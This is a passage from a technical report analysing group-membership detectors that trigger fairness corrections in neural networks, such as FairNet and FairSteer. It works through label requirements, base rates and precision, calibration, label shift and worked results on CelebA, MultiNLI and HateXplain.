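Parikh and colleagues applied one such method to Adult, after removing half the high earners from the group that already had fewer of them. The best probe's AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.58, and the linear probe's fell to 0.56. When they probed people with high incomes and people with low incomes separately, the best AUC was still 0.85, down from 0.99. On the Dutch data, overall AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.52, but AUC within an outcome class rose from 0.77 to 0.79.

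Suppose, for example, that 30% of men and 10% of women have high incomes, and that training forces the activations of the two groups to look the same overall. The network might then represent 20% of each group as high earners, which requires placing some low-earning women among the high earners and some high-earning men among the low earners. Anyone who knows a person's true income can then make a good guess at their sex from whether the network represents them as a high earner.

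On Adult, the method also lowered the network's AUC for predicting income from 0.89 to 0.79 and widened the gap between the groups' error rates from 0.28 to 0.40. A second version, which aligned the groups separately within each income class, reduced that gap to 0.08 and kept the income AUC at 0.86. It lowered the best probe's AUC to 0.62 overall and 0.55 within a class, which would leave a detector with even less information about group membership.

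A detector should therefore read activations that nobody has scrubbed of the attribute, as FairNet's does.

### How many labels the detector needs

Someone has to label examples by group before a detector can learn from them, and such labels may be expensive or sensitive. Zhou and colleagues varied the number of CelebA training photographs that had a hair-colour label:

| Labelled photographs | Detector TPR | Detector FPR | Worst-group accuracy |
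|---|---|---|---|
| None (uncorrected network) | | | 77.7% |
| 163 | 76.0% | 6.95% | 81.9% |
| 813 | 86.7% | 7.73% | 83.5% |
| 1,627 | 89.5% | 8.03% | 84.7% |
| 8,134 | 94.0% | 8.11% | 85.0% |
| 16,269 | 93.9% | 7.04% | 85.5% |
| 81,344 | 95.0% | 4.55% | 85.7% |
| 162,688 | 95.8% | 4.05% | 86.0% |

At CelebA's base rate, the 163 labeled photographs in the first row would include about 24 blond people, only one or two of them men. Even so, the detector found three-quarters of the blond people in the test data, and worst-group accuracy rose by about four points. Overall accuracy stayed between 95.7% and 95.9% throughout.

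Adding labels first raised the true positive rate, which had reached 94.0% by 8,134 labels. The false positive rate rose slightly over the same range, and halving it took 20 times as many labels. If false positives are the main concern, a detector trained on a small labelled sample may be inadequate even if it finds most of the minority. Some of these changes could also come from the threshold, which Zhou and colleagues chose using validation data.

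In the accompanying text, Zhou and colleagues report a slightly different true positive rate with 163 labels (77.0%) and false positive rate with all the labels (3.45%). The false positive rate matches that of the detector in their other CelebA experiments (94.1% and 3.45%), so the text may describe a different set of runs. The differences are too small to change the pattern.

Zhou and colleagues got FairNet's best published results with FairNet-Full, a version that has no trained detector. It uses the recorded hair-colour label to switch the correction on, even at test time. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 88.2%, about two points higher than with a detector trained on every label. That figure shows what the correction could achieve if detection were perfect.

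### Errors in the labels

Zhou and colleagues also corrupted the labels used to train the detector:

| Noise level | Detector TPR | Detector FPR | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.1% | 3.45% | 86.2% |
| 20% | 84.8% | 4.26% | 85.7% |
| 40% | 78.5% | 4.83% | 85.0% |
| 60% | 64.6% | 5.92% | 83.1% |
| 80% | 51.2% | 7.17% | 81.2% |
| 100% | 9.11% | 8.00% | 77.8% |

Flipping every yes-or-no label reverses the labels, but the paper describes 100% noise as random flipping that makes them useless. A detector trained on fully reversed labels should flag the people that the original detector did not, which by this report's calculation means about 6% of blond people and 97% of everyone else. The reversal should begin once more than half the labels are wrong. At 60% noise, only 40% of blond people would still have the label "blond", compared with 60% of everyone else. Yet the detector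 trained at that noise level flagged 64.6% of blond people and only 5.92% of the rest.

The results would make more sense if the researchers had replaced a share of the labels with random ones. At 80% noise, a fifth of the labels would then still be genuine, and at 100% the detector would have nothing to learn, which fits its nearly equal flag rates of 9% and 8%. They do not describe the noise clearly enough to confirm this, so the noise levels cannot be converted to rates of wrong labels.

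The detector in the last row, which was trained on useless labels, flagged only about 8% of people, so the correction rarely ran and the system stayed about as accurate as the uncorrected network. Zhou and colleagues treat this result as evidence of safety, but a broken detector that flagged everyone would have lowered overall accuracy to 94.1%, the same as always applying the correction.

Random errors are also a mild test, because annotators are more likely to disagree about some kinds of people, such as those with light brown or grey hair. A detector trained on their labels would learn to repeat their mistakes.

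### Detection without group labels

When there are no group labels, FairNet can generate its own by looking for unusual activations. On CelebA, Zhou and colleagues used Local Outlier Factor (LOF), a standard algorithm that compares how crowded each point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are:

1. For each photograph, find the k other photographs whose activations are closest to its own. The distance to the furthest of these is its k-distance.
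2. For a photograph A and each of its neighbours B, take whichever is larger: the distance between A and B, or B's k-distance. This reachability distance prevents a few near-duplicates from distorting the result.
3. Average A's reachability distances over its k neighbours, and divide 1 by the average. The result is A's local density.
4. Divide the average local density of A's neighbours by A's own. This is A's LOF score.
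5. Label photographs with high scores "minority" and the rest "majority", then train the detector on these made-up labels in the usual way.

A score near 1 means a photograph's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours'. If its average reachability distance is 3 and each neighbour's is 1, its score is 3, and it is probably an outlier.

The resulting detector flagged 74.2% of blond people and 7.71% of everyone else. Worst-group accuracy rose from 77.9% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy remained at 95.8%. These results are almost the same as those with 163 labels, which one person could probably produce in an hour. Avoiding labelling therefore saves very little work where it is legal and the attribute is visible.

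The method assumes that members of the minority are outliers, but there is reason to doubt that they always are. CelebA's training set has 24,267 blond people. If their activations formed a compact cluster, each would have many close blond neighbours and an LOF score near 1, so the algorithm would miss them. It finds a large minority only if its members are scattered or lie at the edges of denser regions. It will also pick up other rare inputs, such as blurred photographs, odd lighting or members of other small groups. Zhou and colleagues present the link between outliers and minority membership as a hypothesis, and they do not report the value of k or the cut-off for a high score.

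A user without labels also could not tell whether the method had worked. Zhou and colleagues could calculate the 74.2% and 7.71% only because CelebA records hair colour.

Another approach treats a model's mistakes as a sign of group membership. *Just Train Twice*, a method from 2021, trains a network once, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and gives them more weight in a second round of training. The first round has to be short, because a network like the one Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA eventually classifies almost every training photograph correctly, which leaves few mistakes to collect. The mistakes will also include mislabelled and difficult examples from the majority. The method still needs some group labels, because it uses a small labelled validation set to guide the reweighting, as Zhou and colleagues note.

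## Estimating how many flags will be wrong

Zhou and colleagues trained a detector that wrongly flagged 3.45% of people without blond hair, and about 17% of its flags were wrong. The 17% figure depends on how common blond people are. If they were much rarer, most of the detector's flags could be wrong even if its error rates stayed the same.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose that a share p of all inputs belongs to the minority. Correct flags then make up p × TPR of all inputs, and wrong flags make up (1 − p) × FPR, which gives

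precision = p × TPR ÷ [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

The table applies this to 10,000 people, using the published rates of 94.1% and 3.45%. (The results are this report's calculations, as are the other worked examples in this section unless a source is named.)

| Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,412 | 293 | 83% |
| 5% | 471 | 328 | 59% |
| 1% | 94 | 342 | 22% |
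| 0.1% | 9 | 345 | 3% |

As the minority's share of the population shrinks, the number of correct flags falls in proportion, but the number of wrong flags hardly changes because most people belong to the majority at all four base rates.

Dividing correct flags by wrong flags gives a version that is easier to use:

correct flags ÷ wrong flags = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [TPR ÷ FPR]

The first bracket is the odds that a random input belongs to the minority. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a minority input than a majority input. For this detector it is 94.1 ÷ 3.45, or 27.3. At a base rate of 1% the odds are 1 to 99, so there are 27.3 ÷ 99, or 0.28, correct flags for every wrong one. Wrong flags outnumber correct ones whenever the base rate is below about 3.5%.

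One can also run the formula backwards, to find out how good a detector would have to be. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, did this for the tools that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested for a violent offence before trial. The required likelihood ratios apply to any detector:

| Base rate | For 50% precision | For 75% precision | For 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
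| 10% | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| 5% | 19 | 57 | 171 |
| 2% | 49 | 147 | 441 |
| 1% | 99 | 297 | 891 |

Pollanen estimates that the courts' tools have ratios of about 2 to 6. FairNet's detector separates its groups much better, with a ratio of 27, but that would still be far too low for a group that makes up 1% of inputs.

### One detector in three places

The formula is simple, but people can rarely check it against a detector in use because they usually don't know which flags are wrong. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) were able to check it on a detector that looked for economic announcements in the price of stock-market futures. The detector flagged a moment if the price moved unusually far in the next two minutes, and official records showed which flags matched a real announcement.

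| Where they ran the detector | Base rate | Flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates on the Federal Reserve's meeting calendar | 100% | 126 | 100% |
| First Friday of each month, for jobs reports | 82% | 122 | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month, for inflation reports | 10.5% | 596 | 18.3% |

Someone who had validated the detector in the first two places and assumed its precision was fixed would have expected a precision of about 95.5% in the third, whereas the formula predicted 17.7%.

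The first two places gave almost no indication that the detector's false positive rate was about 36%. Every date on the Federal Reserve's calendar had a real announcement, so a false positive was impossible there, and only about 36 of the 200 first Fridays had no announcement. Similarly, if a subgroup detector were validated mostly on members of the minority, its builders would know very little about its false positive rate, even if they knew its true positive rate well.

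### Error rates are averages over people

The formula also assumes that TPR and FPR stay the same when the base rate changes, which is true only if the people within each group stay similar. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors for a different rare event, an attacker taking control of an AI system. At a base rate of 2%, one detector's precision was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were hard cases, which it was more likely to flag by mistake.

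The detector is presumably more likely to wrongly flag people with light brown hair than people with black hair. The 3.45% figure might therefore be too low for a population where light brown hair is more common, regardless of its share of blond people. The majority inputs used to measure the FPR should resemble those the detector will receive in use.

The true positive rate is an average as well. A TPR of 94.1% on CelebA's 2,660 blond test photographs means that the detector missed about 157 people. By itself, the average does not rule out that those 157 included most of the 180 blond men. (If worst-group accuracy refers to blond men, its rise with the correction suggests that the detector found most of them.)

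### A model with two bell curves

A detector does not have one fixed pair of error rates, because its builders can move the threshold. A simple model shows what happens when they do. Take the detector's raw output, before the sigmoid function converts it into a score. Suppose that the raw outputs for the majority form a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that those for the minority form a curve of the same width centred on d. With a threshold at t,

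FPR = 1 − Φ(t)

TPR = 1 − Φ(t − d)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t.

A distance of d = 3.38 reproduces the published rates. The threshold is then at 1.82, which is 1.56 standard deviations below the centre of the minority's curve, so 94.1% of that curve and 3.45% of the majority's curve lie above it. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

Some value of d will fit any single pair of rates, so this match is not evidence that the real outputs are bell-shaped. At a stricter threshold, where the real detector wrongly flagged 1.48% of the majority, the curves predict a TPR of 89%, but Zhou and colleagues measured 62.9%. The model overestimates the TPR at strict thresholds, so its results are better read as illustrations than as forecasts for FairNet.

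### How the training mix moves the threshold

People who want a classifier to find something rare often train it on equal numbers of examples from both groups. This changes what a score of 0.5 means, as does giving the rare group extra weight in the loss.

Minimising cross-entropy trains a detector to output the probability that an input belongs to the minority, given the mix of groups in its training data. Written as log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of probability ÷ (1 − probability), an ideal detector's score has two parts:

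log-odds of the score = log(likelihood ratio of the input) + log[p ÷ (1 − p)]

An input's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely its activations are for a member of the minority than for a member of the majority. The last term depends only on p, the minority's share of the training data. It is log(1 ÷ 99), or −4.6, when the share is 1%, and zero when the data is balanced. Going from a 1% share to balanced data therefore adds 4.6 to the log-odds of every score, which raises a score of 0.01 to 0.5, but it doesn't make the detector any better at telling the groups apart.

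In the two-curve model, the log likelihood ratio of a raw output x is d × x − d² ÷ 2, so a score of 0.5 falls at

t = d ÷ 2 + log[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d

For a detector trained on the natural mix, with 1% minority members, this gives 1.69 + 4.6 ÷ 3.38, or 3.05. For one trained on balanced data it gives 1.69. Both detectors then work in a population with a base rate of 1%:

| Training data | TPR | FPR | Precision |
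|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix, cut at 0.5 | 63% | 0.11% | 85% |
| Balanced, cut at 0.5 | 95% | 4.6% | 17% |

Raising the second detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 would reproduce the first row exactly. Giving minority examples 99 times the weight in the loss would have the same effect as balancing the data. The first detector misses 37% of the minority, so which detector is better depends on how much a correction helps the people who need it and how much it harms those who do not.

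FairNet's own threshold of 0.5 corresponds to 1.82 on the curves, between the 2.20 expected from CelebA's natural mix and the 1.69 expected from balanced data. Zhou and colleagues mention weighted loss as an option, and giving blond people moderately more weight would explain the intermediate value. Inaccurate probabilities would also explain it.

Real classifiers show the same effect. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained medical prediction models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients. They balanced the training data in three ways: discarding majority cases, duplicating minority cases, and creating artificial minority cases by interpolating between real ones. None of these improved the AUC, which fell by 0.002 to 0.01. The predicted probabilities got much worse. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability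 and the outcome (coded as 0 or 1), rose by 0.029 to 0.080. For comparison, if 5% of a population had a condition, a model that predicted 5% for everyone would have a Brier score of 0.048.

Andersen and colleagues add that moving the threshold of a model with accurate probabilities can often achieve the same gain in true positives. Their models did not take activations as input, but the log-odds calculation applies to any classifier that estimates probabilities.

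### Why AUC hides the problem

The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate or the threshold, because it compares the scores of one random member of each group. In the two-curve model it equals Φ(d ÷ √2), or 0.99. Both detectors in the last table have that AUC, but their precisions are 85% and 17%.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with two groups of patients. The AUC was 0.934 in both, but 50% of the first group had the condition, compared with 5% of the second. Average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, was 0.918 in the first group and 0.463 in the second.

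A high AUC also does not guarantee a good TPR at the thresholds someone would want to use. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor that read an AI system's activations had an AUC of 0.957, but with a threshold chosen to keep the false positive rate within 5%, it found only 64% of the cases it was supposed to catch.

A precision-recall curve makes these choices visible. It plots precision against the true positive rate, also called recall, as the threshold moves. Some points from the two-curve model are:

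| TPR | FPR | Precision at a 15% base rate | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04% | 99.6% | 93% |
| 80% | 0.56% | 96% | 59% |
| 90% | 1.8% | 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 4.1% | 80% | 19% |

Raising the TPR from 80% to 95% lowers precision by 16 percentage points when the base rate is 15%, and by 40 points when it is 1%. With a 1% base rate and a 95% TPR, four out of five flags are wrong.

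Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) point out in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that the baseline of a precision-recall curve changes with the base rate p, because flagging people at random gives a precision of p. The average precision of 0.463 in the second group of patients is therefore well above its baseline of 0.05. A curve measured on balanced data would be a poor guide to precision in a population where the minority is rare.

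The area under the precision-recall curve is not generally a better summary than AUC. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show that both areas average the false positive rate over thresholds set at the scores of true members. The precision-recall area first divides each rate by the share of all inputs flagged at that threshold, so mistakes among the highest scores count for more.

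In their simulations, two populations had base rates of 5% and 1%. Selecting models by the precision-recall area mainly improved performance in the 5% population, and in the more realistic of two simulations, the AUC fell in the 1% population. A company that used this measure to pick one detector for several countries could end up with one that works badly where the minority is rarest. For a detector with a fixed threshold, the most useful figures to report are the TPR, FPR and precision at that threshold, along with the base rate.

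### Counting a group by its flags

Someone running a detector might also use its flags to estimate how large the minority is, or how often the network is wrong on minority inputs. Turning probabilities into yes-or-no labels can bias these estimates even when the probabilities are right.

Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, studied a commercial file of US voters that gave each voter's probability of belonging to each of several racial and ethnic groups. The file labelled most voters with their most likely group, and the researchers labelled the rest the same way. Among 6.4 million voters in North Carolina who had stated their race, 28.2% fewer were labelled African American than had identified themselves as such, a shortfall of about 408,000 people. Inaccurate probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points of the shortfall,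 and labelling each voter with the most likely group accounted for the other 11.9.

For example, if ten voters each have a 60% probability of being white and a 40% probability of being Black, the rule labels all ten white, even though on average four of them are Black. Dong and colleagues prove that this bias can occur even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, and that in that case it cannot exceed the model's average uncertainty about the true label. Everyone gets the label of the largest group if the available information is unrelated to race, and the bias disappears if the information is enough to determine each person's race.

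The detector trained on the natural mix in the two-curve model has the same problem. When the minority makes up 1% of inputs, it flags 0.74%, an undercount of about a quarter. The detector trained on balanced data flags 5.5%, more than five times the true share. A detector with FairNet's published rates flags 17.0% of people when 15% are blond.

If only the size of the group matters, adding up calibrated probabilities gives the right answer on average, without labeling individuals. Where labels are necessary, Dong and colleagues choose them jointly so that each group's total matches the sum of its probabilities. In North Carolina, this reduced the total error in the groups' shares from 15.0 to 7.4 percentage points and lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 84.1%. The remaining error came from inaccurate probabilities. Assigning labels at random in proportion to the probabilities gave the same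 totals, but accuracy fell to 77.6%.

For a detector with one minority and one majority, matching the number of flags to the number of minority inputs only requires a different threshold. In the two-curve model at a 1% base rate, flagging exactly 1% of inputs gives a TPR and a precision of about 73% each. Wrong decisions rise from about 48 to 55 per 10,000 inputs. That is a small increase for an accurate count, but the correction still reaches some people in the majority and misses some in the minority.

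### When the base rate changes

A detector may meet a different mix of people after its builders have tested it. They can't observe the new base rate directly if nobody records group membership, but they can observe q, the share of inputs that the detector flags:

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Solving for p gives

p = (q − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

If FairNet's detector started flagging 8% of people, the estimated base rate would be (8 − 3.45) ÷ (94.1 − 3.45), or 5.0%. The precision formula then gives 59%, so about two in five flags would be wrong.

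*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends this method to any number of groups and traces an early version to epidemiologists in 1966. The paper assumes label shift, meaning that the proportions of the groups change but the distribution of inputs within each group does not. Under that assumption, and if TPR and FPR differ, the flag rate changes if and only if the base rate does, so a statistical test on flag rates can reveal a shift.

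The estimate can go wrong in several ways:

- **The inputs have changed.** If new lighting makes brown hair look blond, the FPR rises and the formula reports more blond people.
- **TPR and FPR are close together.** The formula then divides by a small number, which magnifies every error. If they are equal, the flag rate contains no information about p.
- **Most flags are false.** At a base rate of 1%, FairNet's detector would flag 4.36% of people. Using the other published pair of rates, 95.8% and 4.05%, would change the estimate from 1.0% to 0.3%, and an assumed FPR above 4.36% would make it negative.

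Sample size also matters. Even if the error rates were known exactly, the 1.0% estimate from 10,000 inputs would have a margin of about ±0.4 points. Labelling a fresh random sample is the only direct way to check whether TPR and FPR still hold.

Another method uses the scores instead of the flags. As *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (2023) describes it, the expectation–maximisation algorithm starts from any guess at the base rate and alternates between two steps:

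1. Adjust every score to the current guess.
2. Take the average of the adjusted scores as the new guess, and repeat until it stops changing.

The adjustment in the first step is also how one recalibrates scores for a new base rate:

new odds = old odds × [new p ÷ (1 − new p)] ÷ [old p ÷ (1 − old p)]

Suppose a detector trained on data with 15% minority members gives someone a score of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the base rate is now 1%, the new odds are 9 × 0.0101 ÷ 0.176, or 0.52, and the new score is 0.34. At a threshold of 0.5, the system would no longer flag this person.

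Both uses require calibrated scores, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the inputs with a score of 0.7 belong to the minority. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that the algorithm needs full calibration to reach the right base rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) cites experiments in which calibrating the scores before running the algorithm worked better than methods based on flag rates.

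Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, recommends recalibrating after any rebalancing of the training data if decisions will depend on the probabilities. Recalibration may not fully correct them. Andersen and colleagues cite simulations in which standard recalibration only partly corrected models trained on rebalanced data. If the builders used balanced or weighted data and have not recalibrated since, the "old p" in the formula must be the minority's share after balancing or weighting.

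Recalibration does not make the detector better at separating the groups. Pollanen proves that any adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the same pairs of TPR and FPR available. When a group becomes rarer, recalibration lowers all the scores, so a threshold of 0.5 becomes stricter. Precision will usually be higher than without recalibration, but the detector will miss more of the minority.

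### Small validation samples

All these calculations start from measured error rates, and a rare group provides few examples for measuring them. Suppose that a detector finds 19 out of 20 minority members in a validation sample. The measured TPR is 95%, but a standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, runs from about 76% to 99%. For k successes in n trials, its ends are

The 95% Wilson interval for a proportion observed as k out of n is [k + z² ÷ 2 ± z × √(k(n − k) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4)] ÷ (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

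At a low base rate, uncertainty about the FPR affects the estimated precision more than uncertainty about the TPR does. Suppose the same detector wrongly flags 7 of 200 majority members, or 3.5%, with an interval from 1.7% to 7.0%. At a base rate of 1%, the estimated precision is 22%. It rises only from 18% to 22% as the TPR increases across its interval, but falls from 36% to 12% as the FPR increases across its interval.

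Majority inputs are easy to find. If a detector flags none of n majority inputs, the 95% upper limit on its FPR is still about 3 ÷ n. Reaching 90% precision at a 1% base rate requires an FPR of about 0.1%, so confirming that a detector meets this target takes nearly 3,000 majority inputs, even if it flags none of them. Measuring the TPR is harder, because a random sample needs about 2,000 labelled inputs to include 20 members of the minority.

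CelebA's test set is large enough that sampling error is minor. The interval around the 3.45% FPR is about 3.2% to 3.7%, which would put precision between 20% and 23% at a 1% base rate. The two published FPRs differ by more than the width of this interval.

### Several detectors at once

FairNet has a separate detector for each sensitive attribute, and every additional one gives the system another chance to flag someone by mistake. If k detectors make independent errors and each has the same FPR, the share of people outside all the groups who get at least one wrong flag is

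1 − (1 − FPR)^k

If five detectors each have a 3.45% false positive rate and their errors are independent, someone who belongs to none of the five groups has a 16% chance of at least one wrong flag. A member of one of the groups would still have a 13% chance of a wrong flag from the other four detectors.

The detectors' mistakes are probably not independent, since the detectors read activations from the same network and an unusual photograph might confuse several of them. If all five made their mistakes on the same people, only 3.45% of people would get a wrong flag, but each of them could get five unnecessary corrections. If the mistakes never overlapped, 17% would get a wrong flag. Builders can measure the overlap by running all the detectors on the same validation inputs.

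If the detectors' errors are independent, each detector would need an FPR of 0.7% to keep the combined rate at 3.45%. In the two-curve model, this lowers the TPR from 94% to 82% for every group.

Combining several detectors for the same target can also increase false positives. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found that an ensemble of detectors of AI-generated images had a false positive rate 9.4 times higher than that of one of those detectors used alone. At a base rate of 1%, the ensemble's precision would be 13%, compared with 57% for the single detector.

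## Connecting the detector to a correction

A detector helps only when its flag triggers a correction. The correction changes the network's weights in FairNet and its activations in FairSteer.

### A small addition to the weights

A layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. FairNet keeps W and trains a second matrix, which it adds only for flagged inputs:

weights used = W + 1[score > threshold] × BA

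The term in square brackets equals 1 if the detector's score is above the threshold, which switches the addition on, and 0 otherwise, so the network processes unflagged inputs with exactly its original weights. B and A are narrow matrices whose product has the same shape as W, an arrangement called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For example, a 768-by-768 W contains 589,824 numbers. If B has 4 columns and A has 4 rows, together they contain 6,144 numbers, about 1% as many.

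Zhou and colleagues train A and B with a triplet loss. It compares the corrected activations of a minority input, z, with two targets calculated in advance from the uncorrected network:

- m_same is the average activation vector of majority inputs with the same task label.
- m_other is the average activation vector of inputs with a different task label.

loss = max(0, D(z, m_same) − D(z, m_other) + margin)

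D is the ordinary distance between two points, and the margin is a constant, typically between 0.1 and 1. Suppose the activations for a photograph of a blond man are 3 units from the average for men without blond hair and 2 units from the average for women. With a margin of 0.5, the loss is 3 − 2 + 0.5, or 1.5. Training adjusts A and B to reduce the loss. Once the distances are 1.5 and 2.5, the loss is zero and the photograph no longer affects training.

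The later layers already classify dark-haired men well, so a blond man whose activations resemble theirs should get the right label too. If the activations of blond and dark-haired people with the same task label are similar, the network should also make similar errors on both groups, which would lower the EOD.

During training, the task label determines which target to use, but the label is unknown when the network is in use, because it is what the network has to predict. The same A and B have to move blond men towards other men and blond women towards other women. They can do so only if the layer's input already contains information that distinguishes blond men from blond women, even if the uncorrected network uses it poorly.

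### What a flag costs in computation

The detectors have to read some activations before the system knows which weights to use. The network therefore starts with its original weights, the detectors compute their scores, and the system then runs the network with any corrections the scores switch on.

The uncorrected CelebA network needs 0.49 billion arithmetic operations (GFLOPs) per photograph. With FairNet attached, an unflagged photograph needs 0.50 and a flagged one 0.74. For BERT, the language model that Zhou and colleagues used on text, the figures are 10.88, 10.90 and 16.43 GFLOPs.

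A flagged input takes about 50% more computation, although the detectors and corrections together add less than 1% to the number of weights. This is probably because the network runs about halfway before the detector flags the input, then starts again from the beginning. Placing the correction only in layers after the detector could avoid the restart.

The extra computation averages about 8% for the photographs and 4% for the text, which is small because most inputs are unflagged. These averages use the minority's true share of inputs, so false positives would raise them slightly. An always-on correction would add no computation per input, since one could add BA to W once and store the result.

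### Results on CelebA and MultiNLI

The table shows Zhou and colleagues' main results and their ablation, in which they removed parts of the system. "Ordinary loss" means they trained the correction to predict the task label instead of using the triplet loss. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA accuracy | CelebA WGA | CelebA EOD | MultiNLI accuracy | MultiNLI WGA | MultiNLI EOD |
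|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | None | 95.8 | 77.9 | 10.6 | 82.6 | 67.3 | 12.5 |
| Gated correction | In training | 95.9 | 86.5 | 5.6 | 82.6 | 76.5 | 6.2 |
| Always-on correction | In training | 94.1 | 86.7 | 5.3 | 81.0 | 77.2 | 5.7 |
| Gated, ordinary loss | In training | 95.8 | 81.2 | 8.5 | 82.5 | 70.1 | 9.2 |
| Always-on, ordinary loss | In training | 94.3 | 82.3 | 7.8 | 81.3 | 71.8 | 8.9 |
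| Group DRO | In training | 94.0 | 87.4 | 4.7 | 80.8 | 78.2 | 5.5 |
| GSTAR | In training and in use | 94.2 | 85.4 | 6.6 | 80.8 | 76.6 | 6.2 |
| FairNet-Full | In training and in use | 95.9 | 88.2 | 3.8 | 82.6 | 78.5 | 4.7 |

Group DRO trains the whole network to do better on whichever group has the highest loss. GSTAR leaves the network unchanged and sets a separate decision threshold for each group.

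Using the detector to gate the correction raised overall accuracy by 1.8 points on CelebA and 1.6 on MultiNLI compared with leaving the correction always on, but lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.2 and 0.7 points. Most of the improvement in worst-group accuracy came from the triplet loss. On CelebA, the gated correction improved worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points with the triplet loss, but only 3.3 with ordinary loss.

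Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than the gated correction on both datasets, but lower overall accuracy. Its results are close to those of the always-on correction, which suggests that the gate could work with other corrections, for instance by sending flagged photographs to a network trained with Group DRO and the rest to the original. Zhou and colleagues did not try this, so it is unclear how much of FairNet's advantage depends on LoRA.

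Worst-group accuracy on CelebA probably refers to the 180 blond men in the test set. If so, the rise from 77.9% to 86.5% means the network labelled about 15 more of them correctly. The 95% interval around 86.5% would run from about 81% to 91%, and the difference between the gated correction and Group DRO would amount to fewer than two men. Comparisons between methods are somewhat more reliable than that interval suggests, because all the methods were tested on the same photographs. The gain in overall accuracy from gating does not have this small-sample problem, since it covers hundreds of photographs.

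FairNet-Full uses each person's true group at test time, so its 88.2% is not evidence about any detector. Most of the gap between 86.5% and 88.2% probably comes from training the correction on different labels, or from variation between runs, rather than from detection errors. The detector missed 5.9% of blond people, which should lower the score by only about half a point if they would have gained as much as the others. The always-on correction missed nobody and still reached only 86.7%.

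### Two attributes at once

FairNet has a separate correction for each sensitive attribute, so an input flagged by two detectors gets both corrections, either added together or applied in sequence. Zhou and colleagues tested this on HateXplain with BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They first corrected for posts about African Americans, then added a correction for posts about women.

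The parity gap in the table is the difference between groups in the share of posts that receive a positive prediction, correct or not. The TPR gap is the difference between groups in the task model's true positive rate. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| | DistilBERT, uncorrected | Race corrected | Both corrected | BERT, uncorrected | Race corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
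| Race: parity gap | 38.2 | 33.7 | 32.8 | 27.1 | 14.0 | 12.4 |
| Race: EOD | 26.5 | 24.4 | 23.0 | 20.1 | 11.2 | 9.8 |
| Gender: parity gap | 7.4 | 7.6 | 12.9 | 7.6 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| Gender: TPR gap | 13.0 | 13.0 | 2.0 | 18.2 | 16.7 | 8.8 |
| Gender: EOD | 11.3 | 11.2 | 7.4 | 12.9 | 12.6 | 8.2 |
| Accuracy | 79.5 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 79.6 | 79.7 |

The race correction worked much better on BERT, where it nearly halved the EOD, than on DistilBERT. Adding the gender correction did not undo it on either model, and accuracy hardly changed.

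But for DistilBERT the gender correction widened the gender parity gap from 7.6 to 12.9 points, well beyond the variation between runs. (The gap was 7.4 points before either correction.) Zhou and colleagues discuss only the EOD, which improved. The EOD is the average of the true and false positive gaps, so the false positive gap is twice the EOD minus the true positive gap. Using the table's figures, the gender correction increased it from 9.4 points (2 × 11.2 − 13.0) to 12.8 points (2 × 7.4 − 2.0), even though it brought the true positive rates closer together. If "positive" means hateful, harmless posts about one gender became more likely to be mislabelled relative to those about the other.

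The test also leaves out posts about Black women, where two corrections are most likely to interfere with each other. The published measures compare races and genders separately, so they cannot show how the combined correction affected these posts.

### FairSteer: adding a vector to the activations

Li and colleagues built FairSteer to correct biased answers from language models. They built it around BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. One question describes a 58-year-old and a 28-year-old with a meeting scheduled for the next morning and asks who forgot about it. The answer is not in the text, so the correct choice is "not enough information". Other BBQ questions do include the information needed to answer.

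The system works at a single layer, between the 13th and the 15th depending on the model:

1. The model processes the question, and a linear probe reads the activations at the last token (the last word or piece of a word).
2. The probe outputs the estimated probability that the answer will be unbiased.
3. If that probability is below 0.5, the system adds a fixed steering vector to those activations.
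4. The remaining layers continue from the changed activations and produce the answer.

To compute the steering vector, Li and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 110 questions, one ending with the stereotyped answer and the other with the neutral one. They recorded the activations for both versions, subtracted one set from the other and averaged the differences. Their paper defines the order of subtraction inconsistently, but adding the vector reduces bias only if it points from biased to unbiased activations. Because the probe and the vector use the same layer, no computation has to be repeated.

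The table gives accuracy on BBQ when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Model | Uncorrected | Vector always added | Vector added when flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.2% | 39.3% | 46.3% |
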